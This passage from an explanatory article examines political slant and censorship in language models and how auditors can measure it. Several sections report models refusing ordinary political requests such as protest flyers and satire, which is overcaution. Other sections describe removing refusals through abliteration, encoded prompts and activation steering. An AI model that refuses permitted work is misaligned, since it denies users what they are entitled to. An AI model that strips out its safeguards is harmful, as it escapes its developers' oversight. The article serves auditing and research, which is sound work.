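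Wording also mattered. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the probability in Simplified Chinese fell from 0.91 to 0.23. Writers in mainland China constantly repeat that Taiwan is part of China, but they have little reason to say this of the Republic of China, which in their usage ended in 1949, so the new sentence may not have matched the formula Bolt had learned. The longer name could also suggest a Taiwanese author, as Traditional characters do.

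Bolt isn't the only model with such a gap. Ko cites a benchmark in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed all ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Traditional Chinese but only one in Simplified. FineWeb-2 is not the training data of Bolt or of the Qwen model Ko tested, so the link between the web text and their answers remains an inference.

### What post-training can add

Some slanted answers look too uniform to have come from ordinary web text. In Ko's study, when the original Qwen's answers described Taiwan as "an inalienable part of China" or something similar, the phrase appeared within the first 80 characters 96% of the time. Only 25 of Bolt's answers used such a phrase, and almost none opened with it. Qwen probably learned a fixed opening in post-training, while Bolt's occasional use could easily come from pretraining text.

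When asked about Taiwan independence, Bolt gave a stock reply that it was a language model trained by NVIDIA researchers. The reply came in Simplified characters even when the question was in Traditional ones. Because the reply names NVIDIA, it almost certainly comes from NVIDIA's post-training data and not from the web.

American developers can also bring in Chinese models' habits by training on their output. According to Ko, NVIDIA's documentation for Bolt lists data about the model's identity generated by two Qwen models, and other data from Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. NVIDIA says that some output from such models promoted "nationalistic narratives", and that it removed these examples with keyword and pattern filters. Ko couldn't tell whether the filters covered Chinese. Even if they did, a slanted answer without any of the listed words could still have got through.

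NVIDIA also says its tests for unwanted bias were "constrained to English-language inputs". Bolt's English answers about Taiwan would have raised no concern, since the model rejected Beijing's claim in almost all of them.

Ko presents the Qwen, Kimi and GLM data as possible sources of Bolt's slant, but none of this evidence proves that they caused it. Ko notes that the gap between scripts could equally come from pretraining. Whatever the cause, an American developer released a model that, in Simplified Chinese, usually endorsed Beijing's claim to Taiwan.

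### Detecting a topic and selecting a response

Frank proposes that a model internally handles a politically sensitive question in three steps. It detects that the subject is sensitive, selects a response it has learned for such subjects, such as refusing or giving the official version, and then writes the answer. Frank calls the second step "routing" and argues that post-training mostly changes this step, leaving the model's knowledge in place.

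Frank's probe results are limited evidence for the first step. The probes used the model's internal activity to tell 24 sensitive questions from 24 matched control questions, and they got every one right. But probes that separated questions about food from questions about technology also got every one right, as did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With thousands of numbers to work from and only 48 questions, a probe can always find some way to separate two groups.

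In a harder test, Frank trained the probe on five sensitive subjects and tried it on a sixth. Accuracy was between 94% and 100% at each model's best layer, compared with about 50% when the labels were shuffled. Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results, and in two models the average accuracy across the middle layers was closer to 80%. Still, the models seem to represent political sensitivity as something that different subjects share.

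Detecting a sensitive subject doesn't by itself make a model censor it. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini also distinguished the sensitive questions from others, and so did Yi-1.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. Yi refused none of the sensitive questions in English and about 6% in Chinese. Frank thinks Yi detects the subject but hasn't learned to refuse. However, Frank reports only refusals for Yi, so the answers it does give could still be slanted.

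The evidence for the selection step comes mainly from changes in behaviour. GLM-Z1's accurate answers in English show that it had the facts it withheld or slanted in Chinese. Removing the political direction reduced refusals much more than removing directions for sentiment or formality. But no one has traced the step through a model's internal components. Frank calls the account a descriptive framework and acknowledges that other internal arrangements could produce the same results.

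Waight and colleagues' experiment suggests an alternative. Adding more scripted news to their Llama's training text made it more favourable to the Chinese government, without any post-training on politics. Such a model may not need to select a policy, because the official account has become the most likely continuation of a question in Chinese. Frank's explanation seems to fit refusals and stock replies best, while Bolt's shift between scripts looks more like an effect of the training text. Both mechanisms could easily operate in a single model.

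### Other governments

If controlled media influence models through training text, the effect should appear in other countries too. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries, such as Turkmenistan and Denmark, where at least 70% of the speakers of the country's main language live. They asked models questions about each country's politics in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answer in its own language tended to be the one that favoured the government. Messing found a correlation of −0.89 with current models and 38 countries.

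Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text their people publish online, so this correlation alone can't establish the cause. The scoring models also came from the same companies as the models being tested. The Llama experiment makes state media a plausible explanation, but it covered only China.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, found a related pattern in English. Its July 2026 study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, asked ten models from six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. The models refused 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, where the authorities actively punish criticism, and 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK or the US.

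*AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles but declined to write one against Xi Jinping or Thailand's king. Gemini 3 Pro refused to make a flyer against the Thai king, citing Thailand's laws against insulting the monarch, although the request came from Australia, where those laws don't apply.

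These refusals don't mean that the models favoured the governments they declined to criticise. When the Board asked for yes-or-no opinions, the models that gave one were more likely to recommend supporting a government in the freer group. They were also more likely to advise against joining protests in the restrictive countries, usually because of the danger to the protester. A bypass that got one of these models to write the flyer might therefore produce sincere-sounding criticism that doesn't rely on the government's official account.

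The Board could not determine why the models refused more often. The training text may contain more warnings about protest in these countries, or the companies may have trained their models to be cautious. The task probably matters too. The Board asked for material to use against someone in power, while Frank asked mostly about events and policies. In Frank's screen, 29 of 38 models, including all the leading American ones, censored questions about China roughly as often as matched Western questions. Amazon's Nova was the only Western model with a large gap, at 38 percentage points.

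Models don't always favour the country they come from. In March 2025, Chang, Weener and colleagues had four models rate world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) for their peer-reviewed study, *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025). DeepSeek rated Xi higher than GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral did, but it rated Emmanuel Macron higher still. Of the six countries and regions in the test, it gave its highest ratings to Taiwan and Japan. Mistral, a French model, rated Macron no higher than the others did.

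DeepSeek's ratings of Xi and of China rose when the researchers asked in Chinese. The researchers suggest that Western text shaped much of DeepSeek's outlook, and that its developer or its Chinese sources then partly offset that influence. A rating measures only general favourability, though, so a model could give Taiwan a high score and still describe it as part of China.

### What a few sentences of context can do

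Ko gave the abliterated Qwen a four-sentence system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation. In it, Ko told the model that its user was in Taiwan and that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state that Beijing has not governed since 1949. The model could explain Beijing's claims but not present them as fact, and it should answer in Traditional Chinese, or in English if the question was in English.

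With the prompt, the model's scores on Taiwan rose from +0.20 or lower to +0.97 in Traditional Chinese, +0.95 in Simplified and +0.93 in English, close to the maximum of +1. The gap between the scripts almost disappeared.

The prompt stated some of the facts that the test asked about, which makes this result less impressive. The model may only have been following its instructions. It would presumably also follow a prompt that asserted Beijing's position, though Ko didn't try one.

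The prompt didn't mention 1989, but the scores on that subject rose from between +0.42 and +0.67 to between +0.82 and +0.90. Having a user in Taiwan may have made the model more likely to draw on Taiwanese accounts of the crackdown, or the instruction not to present Beijing's claims as fact may have carried over to 1989. In either case, the model could give a different account without any change to its weights.

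Chang and colleagues show that telling a model what attitude to take towards a leader can affect what it accepts as fact. They told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to regard a leader, then asked how far the models agreed with false statements. The more favourable the assigned attitude, the more the models accepted flattering falsehoods, such as a claim that Vladimir Putin had knelt before Xi. The assigned attitude had less effect on their responses to hostile falsehoods, and DeepSeek rejected the ones about Xi and Macron whatever attitude it had been given.

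A system prompt works only while it is there, and the next user who runs the model without it gets the old answers back.

### Changing the training

Retraining can change the default itself. Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, retrained DeepSeek R1 using about 300 topics censored in China and released the result in 2025 as R1 1776. The China Media Project found that the retrained model's English answers had become more nuanced, but its Chinese answers were largely unchanged. A reviewer who checked only the English answers could have concluded that the retraining had worked.

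Compression may bring some of the old behaviour back. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Bau and two colleagues examined a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The uncompressed model resisted censorship, but a compressed copy gave refusals that followed the Party's line. Compression rounds a model's weights, so it might erase small changes made in retraining, much as it cancelled part of the edit to Bolt. Many people download compressed copies to save memory, and they may not get the model that the developer tested.

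The Llama experiment made the same kind of change in the other direction, toward the official account.

Developers can also try to keep slanted text out of the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered out Russian state propaganda. They filtered some Russian text by topic as well, arguing that Russian law has silenced other views on subjects such as LGBT rights and that Russian web pages therefore mostly repeat the state's position. They also cite a Latvian regulator's decisions to block websites linked to Russian state media.

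Blocking websites would miss most copies of Russian propaganda if it spreads the way Chinese scripted news does, mainly through other sites. Filtering by topic catches more copies but may also remove independent writing on the same subjects. Measuring the effect on slant would require training one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, then comparing them.

Ko instead suggests that Taiwan release more writing in Traditional Chinese for training. That might improve answers in Traditional characters without changing those in Simplified, so the gap between the two sets of answers could grow.

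### Pushing the activations

Since removing one direction can stop a model from refusing, Ko tried a similar method to close the gap between the scripts. Ko averaged the difference in activations between Traditional and Simplified versions of the same prompts about Taiwan in the abliterated Bolt, then removed the part of this difference that also appeared in prompts about other countries.

The resulting direction reliably distinguished the two scripts in prompts that Ko had not used to find it, but adding it to the model's activations hardly changed the answers. On the test statements, Bolt scored +0.74 in Traditional Chinese and +0.35 in Simplified. The Simplified score moved by no more than 0.03 at any strength that left the model working normally. At a much higher strength, the model did badly on everything, including the control questions.

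Ko thinks this fits a slant learned from many separate passages better than one trained as a single behaviour. The experiment tested only one model and one way of adding a direction, so another method might still work.

Ko's second attempt targeted Bolt's position rather than the script. Ko compared the model's activations when its answers took Taiwan's side with those when they took Beijing's, and used the average difference to steer the model. The table shows the scores on eight new pairs of statements.

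| Push | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.79 | +0.65 | +0.79 |
| Toward Taiwan's side | +0.84 | +0.71 | +0.84 |
| Toward Beijing's side, same strength | +0.69 | +0.53 | +0.72 |
| Toward Beijing's side, double strength | +0.58 | +0.45 | +0.62 |

The gains were small, and the gap between the scripts remained. When asked in Simplified Chinese whether the Republic of China (Taiwan) is part of the People's Republic, Bolt still began its answer with "Yes". Pushing toward Beijing had a larger effect, partly because the scores started high and had more room to fall. At double strength, the model also began to do worse on the control questions.

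The slant in these models is a default that anyone with the weights can move in either direction. Someone who publishes an "uncensored" copy could also shift its slant, and users would still see a model that answers every question.

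## How can an auditor tell a lost refusal from a lost slant?

When a bypass works, it may only have got the model to answer, or it may also have changed what the model says. To find out, an auditor needs answers to the same questions with and without the bypass. Existing studies suggest the following procedure:

1. Before any testing, write the sensitive questions, a matched control question for each, and a list of facts that a good answer should contain. Include neutral and provocative wordings. In Frank's tests, some Chinese models refused even neutral questions about Tiananmen, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only accusatory or provocative ones, which looks more like general caution than a rule about the subject.
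2. Ask every question plainly and through the bypass, several times each. Use a new chat each time and the same version of the model throughout.
3. Repeat the test in at least two languages, and in both scripts for Chinese.
4. Score refusal, deflection, accuracy and slant separately.
5. Compare slant only on questions that the model answered both ways, and report the other questions separately.

If the bypass removed only the refusal, the model will answer more questions, but its slant on the shared questions will stay the same. If it also removed slant, answers to the shared questions will move closer to the record, while answers to the controls will hardly change. Without controls, an auditor could mistake a bypass that makes every answer vaguer for one that removes slant.

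### Why the average can mislead

Suppose an auditor asks ten questions and scores slant from 1 (neutral) to 5 (the official account). Asked plainly, the model answers four mild questions with an average slant of 1.5 and refuses the other six. With the bypass, it gives the same four answers and also answers the other six, with an average slant of 4.0. The new overall average is

(4 × 1.5 + 6 × 4.0) / 10 = 3.0

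The average has doubled, although none of the earlier answers changed. A correct report keeps the two groups of questions apart:

| | Plain | With the bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average slant, four questions answered both ways | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average slant, six questions answered only with the bypass | No answers | 4.0 |

The auditor can say that the bypass removed the refusals and left the slant of the four mild answers unchanged. The six new answers were heavily slanted, but the auditor can't tell whether the bypass changed their slant, because there are no answers without the bypass to compare them with.

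An auditor can put limits on that uncertainty. If the model had answered the six questions plainly, its answers would have had an average slant between 1 and 5, so the average for all ten would have been between 1.2 and 3.6. The bypass therefore changed the overall average by between −0.6 and +1.8.

Counting refusals as zero would be worse. The plain average would then be (4 × 1.5 + 6 × 0) / 10 = 0.6, which is lower than the score of a perfectly neutral model. Frank scores refusals as 0 but leaves them out of the averages.

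*Framing the Narrative* reports this kind of check on real data, comparing the political positions models took when the user appeared to be liberal or conservative. Claude Haiku 5.5 at first refused 25.5% of the questions from conservative users and 16.2% of those from liberal ones. Its answers to the two groups differed by 0.615 points on a five-point scale, or by 0.579 points on only the questions it had answered for both.

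They then filled in the missing answers with the most extreme values possible. For Haiku, the difference ranged from −0.045 to 1.146, so they couldn't completely rule out zero. For GPT-6 Luna, which answered nearly everything, the range was only 0.676 to 0.682. The extreme case is unlikely, and counting Haiku's missing answers as neutral still gave a difference of 0.551. But this method will always give a wide range for a model that refuses most sensitive questions.

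An auditor can narrow the range by repeating the plain question, in case the model sometimes answers it, or by trying a second, unrelated bypass. If an encoded question and a downloaded copy of the model without the filter both produce a slant of about 4.0, the slant probably doesn't come from the wording of one bypass.

In the example, the matched comparison covers only the mild questions, so its result may not hold for the sensitive ones. It is also a poor basis for ranking models. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias about international conflicts, compares each model only with itself because a score that excludes refusals covers a different set of questions for each model.

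### Refusals can disappear from the data

Many bias audits discard refusals before scoring. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested what this removes, using prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. In one set, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a difference an audit would miss if it discarded refusals.

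Scoring refusals as ordinary text didn't help. With refusals excluded, one word-list measure rated the answers about North Koreans 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 1.95, because a polite refusal contains hardly any biased words. The group that drew more refusals therefore seemed to be treated more fairly. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the completed answers.

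An auditor's text search can miss refusals. In the second set of prompts, 20 of Llama's refusals contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and the original search matched only a straight one. Without those 20, North Korean prompts would have seemed only 1.15 times as likely to be refused as American ones, when the true ratio was 1.76.

### The judge makes mistakes too

Most large studies use a language model to score the answers. Frank compared AI judges with a human rater on 96 answers from edited models. The rater classed 16% as politically evasive, compared with 32% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini flagged 43 answers, and the rater agreed on only 14. The rater considered about half of the other 29 partly factual, and most of the rest generic filler or accurate.

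Gemini also scored the slant in Frank's study, so the scores may be too high for models that give vague or incomplete answers. Some AI models refuse to judge answers about Chinese politics.

Yang and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their AI judges missed more than half of the slanted image descriptions, though human experts usually agreed with the judges when they did flag a response. But the experts agreed with each other much less about slant (0.39) than about refusals (0.97), on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

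We therefore can't simply halve every AI judge's count, or double it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend having people label a sample of the answers and using it to correct the judge's figure:

corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of slanted answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of other answers that it does not flag. The same formula works for evasion. In Frank's sample, Gemini flagged 14 of about 15 evasive answers, a sensitivity of 0.93, and did not flag 52 of the other 81, a specificity of 0.64. If it flagged 60% of a new batch of similar answers, the corrected rate would be (0.60 + 0.64 − 1) / (0.93 + 0.64 − 1), or about 42%. The estimate would be rough because the sample had so few evasive answers.

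The correction can fail if the judge's error rates differ between plain answers and coded answers obtained through the bypass. Suppose 40% of the answers in each set are slanted, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of the fair ones. It catches 80% of the slanted plain answers but only 60% of the slanted coded ones, so it flags 38% of the plain set and 30% of the coded set. Correcting both figures with the error rates from the plain set gives 40% and 29%. The auditor would report that encoding reduced slant by 11 points, even though the true rate was the same in both sets.

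Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this problem in a comparison of two models on biology questions, where the corrected result confidently favoured the less accurate model. People should therefore label a sample from each set of answers, ideally without knowing which set each answer came from.

Scoring with several judges shows which results depend on the choice of judge. *Framing the Narrative* used three, and the average effect of loaded wording was similar with each. But the share of question pairs on which the wording made open-weight models switch sides ranged from 7.8% with one judge to 20.5% with another. When an answer is close to the dividing line, a small difference in scoring can change which side it is counted on.

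### How many questions are enough?

Too few questions can create an effect that isn't there. Frank's screen used only eight prompts in each group, so a single changed answer moved a rate by 12.5 percentage points. Kimi K2's 88-point gap shrank to 9 points with more prompts. The result for Baidu's ERNIE went from −50 points, meaning more censorship of Western topics, to +74 when Frank used 32 prompts per group. Chance alone would rarely cause swings this large, which suggests that the first eight prompts were also unrepresentative.

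Even with 32 prompts in each of two separate groups, the margin of error on the difference in refusal rates is roughly 24 percentage points either way if the model refuses about half the questions in each group. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 200 questions per group. An auditor usually needs fewer when asking the same questions with and without the bypass, because each question's difficulty affects both conditions.

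Asking one question 20 times doesn't replace asking 20 different questions. Repeating a question about Tiananmen shows how much the model's answer varies, but not how it answers questions about Tibet.

### Why "yes" may not be a view

Yes-or-no questions are easy to score, but a bypass can make a model more agreeable in general, as abliteration did with NVIDIA's Bolt. An auditor who tests only statements from one side could mistake this agreeableness for a change of view, so the test should also include the opposite of each statement.

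Models can also lean toward "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models legal texts to classify, first as a choice between two labels and then as a yes-or-no question. In English, the yes-or-no format increased the number of answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also leaned toward "no" when Braun asked whether they disagreed with a classification, even though "no" then meant that they agreed with it. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish, so an auditor can't assume the tendency is the same in every language.

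Ozerov also found that models were much more likely to reason about which answer was expected on the test when they had to answer yes or no. Adding open questions reduces this risk and also shows which facts the model mentions.

### Choosing the reference point

A slant score measures distance from some reference point, which the auditor has to state. Ozerov states that the scores judge how positively an answer describes China's government "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". A lower score after a bypass doesn't necessarily mean that the answers have become more accurate.

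Before running the test, Yang and colleagues instead listed the facts that a good description of each image should convey. They didn't count a response as slanted if it agreed with an official position but stayed faithful to those facts. This avoids penalising true statements, although somebody still has to choose the facts.

It helps to separate checkable facts from contested positions. It is a documented fact that soldiers fired on civilians in Beijing in June 1989. The number of deaths is uncertain, so a good answer gives a range of estimates and their sources. Whether Taiwan and China should unify is a political question, so an auditor can record which positions an answer presents and whether it endorses any, but can't mark one as correct.

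The question "Is Taiwan a country?" combines facts that are easy to check, such as who issues the island's passports and collects its taxes, with its legal status, which governments disagree about. An audit could score the factual part of an answer for accuracy and report what it says about legal status separately.

Ko recommends the same separation. For factual questions about Taiwan, Ko proposes the Constitution of the Republic of China as the reference because Taiwan's main parties govern under it. Ko acknowledges that this choice isn't neutral. Beijing rejects that constitution, so an auditor writing for readers on both sides would probably do better to ask who actually governs Taiwan.

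The answers also depend on how the questions name the two states. In Traditional Chinese, the original Bolt accepted "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China's territory" with a probability of 0.48, but only 0.03 when the statement gave both states their full names. "China" can also mean the Republic of China, so the first version doesn't necessarily express Beijing's position.

Changing the name used for Taiwan can change the verdict. In Simplified Chinese, Bolt's average score on Taiwan was too close to zero to show a lean when the statements said "Taiwan", but clearly pro-Taiwan when they said "the Republic of China (Taiwan)". Both versions of Bolt still scored higher than both versions of Qwen under either name, so the ranking of the two models was more reliable than their exact scores.

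### When a keyword fails a fair answer

Some benchmarks score open answers by searching for listed phrases, much as a keyword filter does. Ko applied the rules of the Taiwan Sovereignty Benchmark, and a stricter version from Ko's earlier work, to 1,152 answers. An answer failed if it contained a phrase associated with Beijing's position, unless it also contained an approved attribution such as "Beijing claims". Together, the two sets of rules failed 576 answers, or half.

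The rules worked well for the original Qwen. Of its 211 failed answers, 206 asserted Beijing's position. But 64 of the original Bolt's 89 failed answers didn't assert it. Many only reported what the Chinese government claims, in wording that wasn't on the list of approved attributions. Across all the models, 16 answers failed only because they denied the claim. For example, "Taiwan is not part of the People's Republic of China" contains the forbidden phrase "part of the People's Republic of China".

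An AI assistant classified the failed answers for Ko and no second rater checked its classifications, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the basic problem is still clear from the examples. Keyword scoring could be especially misleading in an audit of a bypass, because if a model stops refusing and starts explaining what each side claims, its answers will contain more of the listed phrases and it will appear more slanted.

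### Extra checks for code and fiction

An encoded question can fail because the model misreads it. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) reports that models often said they had decoded a message and then answered something unrelated. It classes these as comprehension failures, separate from refusals. An audit needs the same category, because an answer about the wrong subject is neither deflection nor slant.

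Altered spelling can also make a model less accurate on non-political questions. *LANTERN* (2026) found that typing errors lowered scores on a widely used test of general knowledge. The auditor should therefore encode the control questions too. For example, a model might give 60% of the expected facts about Tiananmen when asked plainly and 35% when asked in code. If its score on the Kent State shootings falls from 80% to 55%, both scores have dropped 25 points, so the loss probably comes from the encoding rather than the subject.

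Decoding the reply can also introduce errors, because software may turn genuine numbers into letters. A person should therefore check dates and death tolls against the original reply before marking them wrong.

Coded answers may also be shorter, and a short answer leaves out more facts whatever its politics. An auditor can ask for the same length in both conditions and check which facts are missing. If the coded answer about Tiananmen keeps the date and the students' demands but drops the shooting, while the coded answer about Kent State keeps the shooting, that is evidence of slant. Lengths are harder to compare between languages, because Chinese needs far fewer characters than English to say the same thing. In Yang and colleagues' study, the typical response from Chinese models was 661 characters in English and 197 in Chinese.

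Most details a model invents for a story have nothing to do with slant. The auditor should mark each claim in a story as supported by the record, contradicted by it or invented, and count inventions as slant only if they repeatedly favour one side.

*What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) used a design that an auditor could adapt. Models rewrote accounts of real events as 200-word stories from 12 viewpoints, including those of a victim, a perpetrator and a journalist, with instructions not to invent facts. They also summarized the same accounts. Comparing a story with a summary can show what the fiction added, and changing the narrator can show how much of the apparent slant comes from the narrator's role.

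*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) provides a baseline for plain historical answers, scoring omission, false balance and fabrication separately. With neutral prompts, most non-factual answers softened or left out the worst facts, or presented a false balance, and complete fabrications were rare. If a model's stories about 1989 contain many more fabrications than its plain answers, the auditor should first check whether the same is true for the control events.
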